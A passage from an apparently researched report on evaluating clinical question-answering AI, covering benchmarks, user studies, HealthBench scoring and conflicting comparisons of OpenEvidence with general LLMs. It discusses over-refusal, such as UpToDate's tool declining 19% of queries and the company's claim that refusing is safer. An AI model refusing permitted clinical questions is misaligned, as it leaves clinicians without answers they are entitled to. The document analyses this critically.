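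When the prompt told models to take a position, they did so more often, but they also contradicted themselves more often and gave more reasons that the abstracts did not support. A doctor is probably better off with an honest account of the disagreement than with a made-up reason for ignoring one side of it.

The low scores probably understate what the best current systems can do. Most of the eight models ran with step-by-step reasoning off or set to a minimum. The main judge, also an LLM, passed 15% of a sample of 144 answers to questions with true conflicts, while a second LLM passed 24% of the same answers.

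Missing evidence was easier for these models. When the abstracts did not answer the question, the models responded acceptably 78% of the time on average, and 88% when the prompt described the situation. With that prompt, the four commercial models almost always responded acceptably. This looks inconsistent with Wang and Chen's results, where GPT-5 recognized only 37% of the 1,054 questions on which the Cochrane review had found too little evidence. When GPT-5 answered that there was not enough evidence, it was right 30% of the time.

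The likely explanation is that the tasks differ. Zhang and colleagues gave the models abstracts that visibly addressed something else, such as the effect of prolactin on sodium when the question was about the effect of sodium on prolactin, whereas GPT-5 had to recall the state of a whole field. A clinical system's task is somewhere in between. If its search finds nothing, it can't easily tell whether the evidence doesn't exist or the search missed it, so it should report that it found no studies rather than that none exist.

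### Scoring the six criteria

An evaluator can turn each criterion into a test, though some tests need a clinician at every step.

| Criterion | A possible test | Who does the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources | On questions that a guideline or systematic review covers, count how often the system cites it. Compare stated evidence grades with published ones. | Mostly software |
| Guidance | Count answers that name an action, the patients it applies to and, for drugs, the dose and duration. | Trained readers, or an LLM judge checked against them |
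| Local fit | Change the patient's details or location and see whether the answer changes as the local guideline requires. | A clinician or pharmacist |
| Rationale | Measure citation coverage and support rate. | Experts on a sample, an LLM judge on the rest |
| Conflicting evidence | Give the system opposing sources in both orders and count how often its answer changes. Check whether it reports the disagreement. | Software for the changes, a clinician for the rest |
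| Uncertainty | Mix in questions without good evidence. Count both false certainty and needless refusals. | Software, once experts have labeled the questions |

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) offers one way to test how a system handles conflicting evidence. It uses 920 yes/no health questions, each with one document that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. Each LLM answers with no document, with only the correct one, with only the incorrect one, and with both in each order. If changing only the order changes the answer, the model is not weighing the evidence. The documents are ordinary web pages, so someone evaluating a clinical system would want to replace them with guidelines and trials.

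A test of how a system handles uncertainty needs to count unnecessary refusals as well as false certainty, because a system could avoid all false certainty by refusing every question. If 20 of 100 test questions lack good evidence, a system that always declines would get those 20 right but give no help with the other 80.

Local fit is the hardest requirement to test automatically. The expected answers for the six UTI patients in the first table come from a national guideline, so a Nottingham clinic would have to change some of them to match its local guideline and revise them when that guideline changes. A vendor therefore can't run this test once and publish a score that holds everywhere. A clinician also has to judge how much harm each error would do.

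Reporting the six results separately is better than averaging them. An answer that cites the right guideline, quotes it accurately and states its limits is still dangerous if it recommends an adult dose for a four-year-old.

The most useful reply may also be a question. Without the patient's kidney function, a system can't choose between nitrofurantoin and pivmecillinam, and it could request the eGFR before recommending either. BioASQ's rules don't provide for such replies, which would almost certainly get no credit.

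## How rarely these systems have been tested with users

A system can meet all six criteria on paper and still fail a clinician who phrases the question badly or stops reading after the first line of the answer. Only a user study would reveal this, and researchers have run very few. The best count for the years before LLM chatbots comes from Kell and colleagues' 2024 review of 79 studies.

### What the 2024 review counted

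On February 7, 2023, the reviewers searched PubMed and three libraries of computing research, and followed up citations. They kept 79 of the 7,506 records they found. Each study had to describe a complete question-answering system for health professionals, appear in English in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and evaluate the system either on a set of questions and answers or with users.

The reviewers found no tool for judging the quality of such studies, so they adapted PROBAST, a checklist for models that predict a diagnosis, by replacing patients with questions and diagnoses with answers. They rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design did not properly test what it set out to test, and how well its questions, models and answers applied to general clinical practice.

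| What the reviewers counted | Studies (of 79) |
|---|---|
| High overall risk of bias | 85% (about 67) |
| System had a user interface | 13 |
| Fully met at least one of the six criteria | 8 |
| Reported an evaluation by users | 7 |

The 67 papers (85%) rated high-risk got that rating mainly because of their questions, which were often unrealistically simple, covered too few of clinicians' needs or came from people who were not clinicians. A team could calculate its F1 score correctly on such questions and still get a high-risk rating. The answers were mostly rated "unclear", because many papers did not properly describe where the answers came from or how the team had scored them.

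The figure of eight depends on strict rules, which Kell and colleagues give in the appendix to their preprint. A system that searches PubMed only partially meets the reliable-sources criterion unless it also rates its sources, because PubMed contains opinion pieces as well as trials. Since 71 of the studies took answers from PubMed or MEDLINE, few could fully meet this criterion. The reviewers also applied the rules unevenly, crediting five studies with reliable sources but rating the sources of one of these, a comparison of search engines, as not at all reliable in the appendix. Either way, only about one study in ten fully met any criterion, and none met all six.

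### Seven, 13 or one

The review gives three different figures for user testing. According to the abstract, seven studies reported user evaluations. The results section lists 13 studies of seven systems with a user interface, meaning a screen where someone can type a question and read the answer. The conclusion mistakenly describes all 13 as studies that "evaluated the usability of the systems", although three of them, about a Geneva system called EAGLi, do not appear among the studies with usability measures. Elsewhere in the results, the reviewers call a single survey "the only usability study".

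Seven is the most sensible count of user studies, though it is probably too high. The reviewers don't list the seven, but they most likely meant the studies in their table of measures that used a rating scale, since there are exactly seven of those. Two of them hardly count as user studies. Tutos and Molla, in *A Study on the Use of Search Engines for Answering Clinical Questions*, put physicians' questions to five search tools and had a person judge the output. In *Evaluation of the Clinical Question Answering Presentation* (Cao, Ely and colleagues, 2009), the only judge was a physician who was also a co-author. Two more of the seven, both from 2007, compared the same four tools and may describe the same experiment.

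All seven appeared between 2006 and 2015. Sorting the review's list of studies by year shows what happened next:

| | Up to 2015 | From 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in the review | 27 | 52 |
| Test questions from an expert panel, usually BioASQ's | 2 | 44 |
| Answers or system rated on a scale by a person | 7 | 0 |

User testing was uncommon at first and then disappeared from this literature as shared question sets took over. (For comparison, the journal version has 188 studies that measured accuracy, which is impossible in a review of 79. The preprint has 47.)

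### Did any system show its uncertainty?

The review is also inconsistent about uncertainty. The abstract states that no system communicated how confident it was in its answers or sources, but according to the results, one system did communicate uncertainty. That system, a claim checker that Rakotoson and colleagues published in 2022, could answer "balanced" or "neutral" as well as "yes" or "no". Both statements could be true if the reviewers counted "balanced" as an expression of uncertainty but not as a level of confidence, though they do not explain the discrepancy.

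The claim that no system showed its confidence is too strong. *Usability survey of biomedical question answering systems* (Bauer and Berleant, 2012) found that EAGLi listed possible answers with a confidence level for each. EAGLi is one of the systems in the review, although the papers the reviewers read may not have described this feature.

Nearly all the systems scored candidate answers to choose among them, so their developers could easily have shown users the scores. Doing so might not have helped, because such a score may only rank the candidates, and a top-ranked answer can still be wrong.

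### The early user studies

#### The MedQA system

The MedQA system (unrelated to the MedQA dataset of exam questions) answered questions of the form "What is X?" with a short summary built from web pages and MEDLINE abstracts. Yu and Kaufman, in *A Cognitive Evaluation of Four Online Search Engines for Answering Definitional Questions*, compared it with Google, PubMed and OneLook, a portal to online dictionaries.

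Four physicians training in biomedical informatics at Columbia University took part in May 2006. Each answered 12 questions, using two of the four tools per question for up to five minutes per tool, for a total of 96 searches. The physicians pasted the best text they could find into a document, talked through what they were doing, and rated answer quality and ease of use from 1 to 5. Software recorded their screens.

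| Average per search | Google | MedQA system | OneLook | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 70 | 59 | 83 | 182 |
| Actions, such as opening a document | 4.4 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 10.3 |
| Quality of answer (1–5) | 4.90 | 2.92 | 2.77 | 2.92 |
| Ease of use (1–5) | 4.75 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.36 |

Google did best on quality and ease of use, while the MedQA system needed the fewest actions. MedQA was about 10 seconds faster than Google on average, but this is weak evidence of an advantage because its times varied widely (standard deviation 58 seconds) and the average excludes searches in which it found nothing. It had no answer to three of the 12 questions.

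The recordings show why PubMed was so slow. One physician, asked "What is vestibulitis?", got 251 records, starting with some about psychological problems, and tried several links to full articles that did not work. The physician spent nearly four and a half minutes on PubMed, compared with just over one minute on the MedQA system, and said that PubMed had the information but not in a useful form. A benchmark that scored only the final answers would not have measured this difference. Part of the time saved may be due to the order, though, since the physician used PubMed first and knew more about the condition when using MedQA.

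The physicians also rated some failed searches higher than others. When the MedQA system or OneLook reported that it had found nothing, they gave the answer a 1 for quality. When Google or PubMed returned documents in which they could not find the answer, they gave it a 2 or 3, and commented that even these documents often taught them something. That is reasonable for a list of documents, but if clinicians rate LLMs the same way, a system that reports finding nothing will get worse ratings than one that returns something loosely related. BioASQ's rules also penalize systems that report finding nothing.

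Yu and Kaufman's selection method favored questions that QA systems could answer. They started from 4,653 questions that physicians had asked in clinical settings, of which only 138 (3%) asked for a definition. An assistant put randomly chosen definition questions to another QA system, BrainBoost, and kept the first 12 for which it returned an answer. With four participants and only definition questions, the study is best read as a pilot, and Yu and Kaufman describe it as formative.

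#### AskHERMES

AskHERMES took longer questions, such as a description of a patient followed by a query. In the 2009 study, John Ely, the physician who led the Iowa research on doctors' questions, rated the system's answers to 20 random questions from the same collection of 4,653. He scored two versions of each answer from 0 to 5 for completeness, one made of separate sentences and the other of passages of adjacent sentences.

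The passages averaged 1.15 and the sentences 0.55. Eight of the 20 passage answers and 14 of the sentence answers scored zero, and no answer in either format scored 5. Neither format was close to being useful in a clinic. Kell and colleagues report the result as the opinion of "clinicians", but it was the opinion of one clinician, who had helped write the paper.

Cao and colleagues discuss a question about the dose of the allergy drug Zyrtec for a three-year-old. AskHERMES returned a sentence from a study in which children aged two to six took 5 mg a day for three weeks. The sentence describes what researchers gave children in an experiment, not what a doctor should prescribe. It would still score well on a benchmark that counts matching words, because it has the right drug, the right age group and a dose.

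Two years later, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2011) asked physicians to compare AskHERMES with Google and with UpToDate, a subscription reference work. The physicians scored each tool on ease of use, answer quality, time spent and overall performance. AskHERMES performed about as well as the other two, and its developers thought it might do better on complex questions. That is a large improvement on the 2009 scores, although the two studies measured different things. The developers ran the test themselves, and the study was small, so it may have been too small to show a difference between the tools.

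#### CliniCluster

CliniCluster grouped its answers to treatment questions by the treatment studied and what it was compared with, and labeled each answer with the type of patient and the outcome. Vong and Then (2015), in *Information seeking features of a PICO-based medical question-answering system*, asked 20 health care providers to look at 25 questions that the system had already processed and fill in a 16-item questionnaire. Most agreed that the groups and labels helped them narrow the results and find relevant documents.

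The 2024 review calls this survey the only usability study. It had the most participants of the early studies described here, but a buyer can learn little from it. Participants did not bring their own questions, and the study did not compare the system with another tool or test whether anyone reached a correct answer. Participants who already knew more about the topics were more satisfied, which might mean that the system suits experts or that it is hard to follow without background knowledge.

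#### A usability survey without users

Despite its title, the 2012 *Usability survey* had no participants. One of its two authors tried askHERMES, EAGLi and HONQA, a system that searches certified health websites, and compared their speed, interfaces and answers. Bauer and Berleant judged askHERMES the most usable, mainly because it responded fastest and returned something for any kind of question, though they noted that it often returned too much. The 2024 review does not include this paper, so it does not affect the count of seven.

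#### What researchers on ordinary search managed

Studies of ordinary search tools from the same years were far larger. In *Answers to Questions Posed During Daily Patient Care*, 70 hospital doctors in internal medicine used a portal to search for answers to 2,986 questions about their own patients between October 2005 and March 2007. In the 1,125 searches that used a single database, doctors found at least a partial answer 83% of the time with UpToDate and 63% of the time with PubMed. The doctors decided for themselves whether they had an answer, so the study does not show that the answers were right. Still, researchers were able to collect thousands of real questions from working doctors while Yu and Kaufman were testing 12 questions on four trainees.

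Smaller studies in real clinical settings were also possible. For *MEDLINE as a Source of Just-in-Time Answers to Clinical Questions*, researchers gave two resident physicians phones with a MEDLINE search tool that attached a user ID to every request.

### After LLMs arrived

The 2024 review only covers research up to a little over two months after the release of ChatGPT. Nine of its studies used language models, but mainly older ones such as BERT, which picked out or ranked passages instead of writing an answer. The count of seven therefore doesn't cover the kind of system a hospital would buy today.

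*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% (about 26) used data from real patient care. The most common task, in 45% of the studies, was testing medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions.

This 5% can't be compared directly with the seven in 79. It covers every use of LLMs in health care, and it is the share of studies that used real patient data, not the share that tested the models with users. It includes a study that runs an LLM on old patient records with no clinician involved, but excludes one in which 100 doctors use an LLM on invented cases. The share of studies with users could be higher or lower than 5%.

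The evidence on a single product, OpenEvidence, was a little better in 2026 but still poor. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reviews 11 peer-reviewed studies published up to January 2026, eight of them mainly about OpenEvidence. The review accepted studies in simulated as well as real clinical settings, so the number that observed clinicians with their own patients may be lower. It concluded that there was little evidence relative to how widely the platform was used, and called for prospective studies with clinical outcomes. The company claimed at the time that about 400,000 US physicians consulted the platform daily.

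The review found that OpenEvidence often reinforced clinicians' decisions instead of changing them. This could be useful if the decisions were right, since a quick confirmation saves time and worry, but it would be a problem if the system tended to confirm whatever plan the question implied. To distinguish these cases, a user study would need to record what clinicians intended to do before they saw the answer and check whether those plans were right.

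Randomized experiments with LLM tools, such as the Arkangel AI trial by Monsalve and colleagues, have since begun to appear. Each provides better evidence than any of the seven early studies, but they are few compared with the number of products on sale.

### Why there are so few

Testing a system with users takes much longer than running a benchmark. In Yu and Kaufman's study, one physician had finished nine of the 12 questions after about an hour and a half, so the four sessions probably took around eight hours in total. Coding the recordings took about 30 hours, or 19 minutes per search. A developer can score a system on a BioASQ test set in minutes and repeat this after every change.

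But most user studies do not need such detailed coding. If doctors answer 60% of questions correctly with ordinary search and 70% with a new system, a study needs about 350 independent answers with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes each, those 700 answers would take 58 hours and cost just under $9,000 if doctors were paid $150 an hour. The real cost would be higher, because someone has to grade the answers. The study would also need more of them, since answers from the same doctor tend to be alike. That is a lot of money for a doctoral student but not for a company with hundreds of thousands of users. So cost is a better explanation for the small size of the early studies than for the absence of later ones.

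**Ethics approval.** Yu and Kaufman needed approval from Columbia's review board, which a benchmark test normally doesn't require. Getting approval adds paperwork and delay, especially for computer scientists without links to a hospital. But it is unlikely to be the main obstacle for studies in which doctors answer written questions, since no patient's care depends on the result. It is a more serious obstacle for trials in patient care.

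Publishing incentives are probably the most important reason academic researchers rarely test these systems with users. BioASQ offers free questions, a yearly deadline and a workshop where teams can publish their results, and a higher score is an easily understood contribution. Kell and colleagues conclude that computer scientists built most of the systems with limited input from clinicians, and designed them to do well on benchmarks. In their list of studies, the share with expert-panel questions rose from two of 27 to 44 of 52, which fits this explanation.

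The focus on benchmark scores also explains the lack of interfaces, since building one takes weeks and doesn't raise a score. Only 13 of the 79 studies were about a system with an interface where a clinician could type a question. The other teams would have had to build one before they could run a user study.

The shift by year is not proof, because the review's search would have missed a team that described its product for clinicians as "decision support". Some user testing may have moved to journals the reviewers did not cover, or been described in terms they did not search for.

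The OpenEvidence reviewers list the platform's continuous updates as a limitation. Such updates give developers an excuse not to wait for a long study, but they can't explain the scarcity of user studies before 2023, when systems changed much more slowly. They are also a weaker objection to short experiments than to year-long trials. A two-week study of how doctors phrase questions, or how often they open the cited papers, may stay useful for longer than a benchmark score because doctors' habits change more slowly than models do.

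A company that runs a QA system can see what users ask, whether they rephrase their questions and which sources they open. It may also run its own user tests, but it has little reason to publish disappointing results. The JAMA study of OpenEvidence shows that companies can share such data. A hospital would learn more about a system's usefulness from even a small sample of questions linked to what the doctors did next than from a count of questions.

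### What the counts leave out

The true number of user tests is higher than the published counts. Kell and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded purely qualitative studies, such as user interviews, and missed preprints, theses, papers in other languages and systems that nobody had written up. They also did not search all the research on clinical decision support, a wider family of tools that sometimes includes a QA system. Health providers may have deployed and tested systems without publishing the results.

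Companies and researchers are more likely to publish good results than bad ones, so the unpublished tests may well be less favorable than the published ones. But a hospital that ran a successful pilot and kept using the system without publishing its results would also be missing from the count.

A buyer can fill part of this gap by asking the vendor for its unpublished user tests. The buyer should ask about every test the vendor has run on the product, including the number and type of participants, the source of the questions, the version tested and all the outcomes measured. If the vendor sends one test out of several, the buyer should ask what happened in the others.

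## Rating answers to questions clinicians really asked

Expert ratings cost less than user studies because nobody has to watch clinicians at work, and they can still use questions that clinicians really asked. In June 2026, two groups of American researchers published such ratings, in which physicians graded answers without knowing which system had written them. One group found that general-purpose LLMs gave better answers than OpenEvidence, and the other found the opposite.

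Both groups also took some questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark from OpenAI that grades free-text answers against lists of criteria.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). That is about ten criteria per conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the conversations are simulated, and their users include both patients and clinicians. OpenAI produced some with a model and others by having people try to make models fail.

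The list of criteria for one conversation is its rubric. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for wrong or harmful content. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose a doctor asks how to treat a lower urinary tract infection in a woman of 30, and the rubric has these four criteria (invented for this example):

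| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a first-choice antibiotic | +8 | Met | Met |
| Gives a three-day course | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Mentions checking kidney function | +7 | Not met | Not met |
| Recommends a seven-day course | −6 | Not met | Met |

The positive points add up to 20. Answer A scores 13/20 = 0.65, and answer B scores (8 − 6)/20 = 0.10. An answer that only recommended a seven-day course of the wrong drug would get −6/20 = −0.30. The scoring rule in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) changes this to zero, so a harmful answer gets the same score as an empty one. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, keeps negative scores for single cases.

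A rubric can penalize a specific mistake, which ROUGE can't do. But the score depends on which criteria the physicians thought of and how many points they gave each. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for weighting its criteria without stating a rationale or linking the weights to the strength of the evidence.

A HealthBench score also depends on the judge. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 16.3 points higher (out of 100) with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1, and 27.4 points higher on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Two HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if the same judge produced both.

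### General models ahead: the NYU Langone study

The first of the two studies, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, appeared in Nature Medicine on June 12, 2026. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues at NYU Langone Health in New York tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of the UpToDate reference work, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They also included the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results.

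According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) for the paper, the first version of the study used only public benchmarks, with 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 questions from HealthBench, and GPT-4.1 was the only judge. One reviewer objected that no physician had checked the results and that OpenAI had made HealthBench, the judge, and one of the best-scoring models, GPT-5. The researchers replaced the single judge with a panel of three LLMs from different companies and added a test with physicians as raters, which they later agreed to treat as their main evidence.

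The test used 100 queries that clinicians had put to the hospital's secure version of GPT. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

| System | Mean rating (1–4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

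All 12 physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with a mean of 2.84. If the overall figure is the mean of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on correctness, completeness and safety, and it would still have finished behind Claude if it had also scored 3.37 on clarity.

The researchers sorted raters' 101 notes on low-scoring answers by type of error. OpenEvidence's answers received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganization but only 4 of the 20 about factual errors. The notes were optional, so these counts are a rough guide.

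The physicians found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or invented facts, but 100 questions are too few to rule one out. If one system gave harmful answers 4% of the time and another 9%, a study would need nearly 400 questions per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### OpenEvidence ahead: Real-POCQi

Three days after the first study appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison, Katie Palmer (2026) reported in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* Their paper came out less than two weeks later. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on Real-POCQi, a set of 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence between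 June 7 and 14, 2026.

An LLM reworded each question slightly to protect privacy. Each of 149 physicians then saw questions from their own specialty, with answers from two randomly chosen systems side by side. They compared the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, choosing "much better", "somewhat better" or "about equal" for each. Two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the main analysis used their ratings. The rest also saw the citations.

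The main measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses. On accuracy, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and lost 14.7%:

win difference = 45.0 − 14.7 = 30.3 percentage points

The other 40.3% were ties. (Feng and colleagues' methods section describes these head-to-head rates as covering both groups of physicians, while the caption of the figure describes them as text-only.)

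Even with a win difference of 30, raters judged OpenEvidence's answer more accurate in fewer than half of the comparisons. Win difference measures how often one answer is better, not how much better it is. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win, OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 9.6, so most of the lead came from answers that raters found somewhat better.

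The next table gives each system's average win difference against the other three in the text-only group.

| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

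OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, even though these raters could not see any citations. They could judge it only by the sources an answer named in its text or by how authoritative it sounded.

### What could explain the opposite results

The studies differed in nearly every choice that a researcher makes when designing such a test.

| | NYU Langone | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 that clinicians put to a hospital's GPT | 620 that physicians put to OpenEvidence |
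| Raters | 12 physicians | 149 physicians |
| Raters matched to questions by specialty | Not reported | Yes |
| Type of rating | Each answer alone, 1–4, with a description for each grade | Two answers compared |
| Dimensions found in only one study | Safety, clarity | Clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| Form of the answers | Each system's own length and layout | Own length, same layout |
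| Version of OpenEvidence | Website, probably February 2026 | Direct connection (API), June 15, 2026 |
| Who collected the ratings | The researchers | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the questions came from users of one kind of system, and that kind did best. Clinicians learn what a tool is good at and take their other questions elsewhere, so a sample of questions from a tool's users probably favors that tool. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this for OpenEvidence, and it applies equally to the hospital's GPT, although Gemini got the top score in that study.

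Eric Oermann, the senior researcher on the NYU study, told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask short questions, while those in Real-POCQi were far longer. The random sample of 20 Real-POCQi questions that Feng and colleagues published doesn't support this. The questions average about 13 words. The longest has 30, and one is just "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

Half of the questions were supposed to contain information about a patient, but none of the 20 sampled questions clearly describes one, although two are specific enough that the doctor may have had someone in mind. A sample like this would be very unlikely if half of the final set described a patient. The filter that removed identifiable patient data, or the rewording, may also have removed much of the clinical detail. Real-POCQi may therefore contain fewer patient-specific questions than intended, and benchmarks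 already tend to leave these out.

The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored below the general models on it in the NYU study, but in the Real-POCQi study, specialists preferred its answers on 187 HealthBench questions. Its win difference for accuracy was 14.1 points on those questions (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 25.3) and 24.7 on questions from its own users. OpenEvidence may have an advantage on its own users' questions that explains the gap of about ten points, though the intervals overlap. The remaining lead must come from something else, such as how the answers were graded or which versions were tested.

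Differences in rating dimensions and layout are probably an important reason the two studies' results differ. Clarity was OpenEvidence's weakest point in the NYU study, but Real-POCQi left it out and included sources and verifiability, the main selling points of a tool that cites medical literature. Feng and colleagues also displayed all answers in the same layout, which may have hidden some of the disorganization that NYU's physicians complained about.

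NYU's researchers did not change the length or layout of the answers, arguing that clinicians have to read them as the product presents them. That is the right choice for a hospital that wants to know how a product will work for its staff. Using the same layout for every system is better for comparing the content of the answers, and makes it harder for raters to recognize a product by its style.

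**Versions.** Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the NYU study used a preview version. OpenEvidence had about four months to improve between the two tests. Gemini was well ahead of OpenEvidence in February and well behind in June. An upgrade to OpenEvidence could explain the reversal, but so could any of the other differences between the studies. The NYU researchers collected some of OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 and the general models' answers in February 2026. If they used the older answers for the two public benchmarks, OpenEvidence was at a disadvantage on them.

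OpenEvidence released three new models in September 2026, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Neither result therefore describes the current product.

Matching raters to questions by specialty should make ratings of accuracy more reliable, because a cardiologist is more likely than a dermatologist to notice a wrong threshold in an answer about heart failure. But it also makes the raters unlike many of the users, who often ask about fields they don't know well. A specialist may find an answer clear when an emergency doctor would not. Feng and colleagues concede that matching may make ratings of clinical utility worse.

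On a scale from 1 to 4, two good answers can both get a 4, which hides any difference between them. A paired comparison can reveal that difference, and Feng and colleagues cite research in which paired comparisons were substantially more accurate than rubrics. But a paired comparison can't show whether either answer was good enough, so a system could win every comparison with answers that no doctor should follow. The type of rating can make one system's lead look larger or smaller, but it isn't an obvious reason for the systems' ranking to reverse.

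Raters in the Real-POCQi study preferred longer answers. The next table shows win differences for accuracy by whether a system's answer was longer or shorter than the other system's.

| System | When its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 35.9 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | −23.2 |

The effect of length is between 19 and 32 points, about as large as OpenEvidence's lead. Longer answers may also contain more correct information, so this effect may not all be bias. Length probably explains much of GPT-5.5's last place, since its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. It doesn't explain OpenEvidence's first place, because OpenEvidence led even when its answer was shorter.

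OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians between June 16 and 21. Of these, 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, for which the company paid them. Physicians with an OpenEvidence account were more likely to complete it (1.6%) than those without one (1.0%).

The low response rate is less of a problem here than it would be in an opinion poll about OpenEvidence. Its fans would be more likely to reply to a poll, but here they can't deliberately favor its answers without knowing which ones they are. Regular users might still recognize its style or simply be used to it. Account holders gave it a win difference for accuracy of 33.8, and other physicians gave it 22.6. The second figure is safer because those physicians are less likely to be familiar with OpenEvidence, and it still shows a clear lead.

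Raters who also saw citations gave OpenEvidence a bigger lead on every dimension. On verifiability, its lead was 59.7 with citations and 26.2 with text alone. OpenEvidence's citations may be better, or they may have revealed which answer was its own.

No one has yet varied these factors one at a time. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, so another group could have physicians grade the same answers on NYU's scale. Outsiders can't do the reverse, because NYU released only sample questions.

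### A third comparison, on harm

NOHARM, a benchmark from the ARISE research network, measures how often an answer could seriously hurt a patient. Its questions come from real requests for specialist advice. In the July 2026 results that Palmer reports, the four clinical systems (OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health) made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The most common severe error was leaving out a critical recommendation.

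This result favors the clinical tools as a group, but no difference among the four was statistically significant. Doximity nevertheless advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence.

### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of "an obvious conflict of interest and inattention to basic data contamination concerns". By contamination it meant that general models had probably seen the public test questions, and their answers, during training. The objection is sound for MedQA and HealthBench, and the journal's reviewers had raised it too, but it doesn't apply to the 100 private queries, where the general models also did better.

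The company also objected to HealthBench's criteria. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes its complaint that an answer scored 20% worse for lacking a specific email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the division of Wolters Kluwer that owns UpToDate, told Palmer that LLM judges "tend to reward family resemblance". Both criticisms are reasonable, but again they don't explain why 12 physicians agreed with the judges.

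The alleged conflict of interest was that NYU was building its own clinical AI. OpenEvidence claimed that the researchers had asked it for access in order to power that system, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company declined. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the company wrote to the journal demanding a retraction and a public apology. The researchers had submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, more than six months before it came out. Oermann stood by the results and told Spichak that the team had disclosed its interests as the journal and its institution required.

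OpenEvidence had a more direct interest in Real-POCQi. It supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, and emailed and paid the physicians. But none of the researchers works for the company. They fixed the analysis in advance, and Feng ran it without knowing which system was which. Anyone can check the calculations using the published data, though not how the company chose the questions or the physicians.

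UpToDate's strongest objection was about refusals. Its tool declined to answer 19% of NYU's queries, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the three general models. The company's chief medical officer argued, in a comment in The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*, that refusing vague or risky questions may be safer, and that the study "confused clinical quality and complete-sounding answers".

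Refusals could account for UpToDate's last place. Suppose that its mean of 3.17 includes the refusals and that raters gave each of them a 1 on every dimension. Then the queries it did answer averaged

(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 = 3.68

which is higher than Gemini's overall mean. If raters gave refusals a 2, the figure is 3.44, slightly below the general models. So whether UpToDate's answers were the best or merely good depends on how the study scored its silences. A hospital should look at refusals and answers separately. A doctor who gets no answer loses a minute, while one who gets a bad answer may act on it, but a tool that refuses one question in five will also lose users.

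Companies tend to object to benchmarks when they do badly on them. Kucharski notes that OpenEvidence had earlier announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026, three months after the company complained about contaminated test sets, Bruce reported that one of its new models had scored 100% on the MedQA dataset.

### How far the raters agreed

When two physicians rated the same pair of answers in the Real-POCQi study, their ratings were within one step of each other about 75% of the time. Two people choosing at random from the five options would be that close 52% of the time, so the agreement is weaker than it sounds.

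Feng and colleagues also report weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as partial agreement. It was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the dimensions, which is only fair agreement by the usual standards, though they call it moderate to high. For verifiability it was 0.09, so physicians hardly agreed at all about which answer was easier to check.

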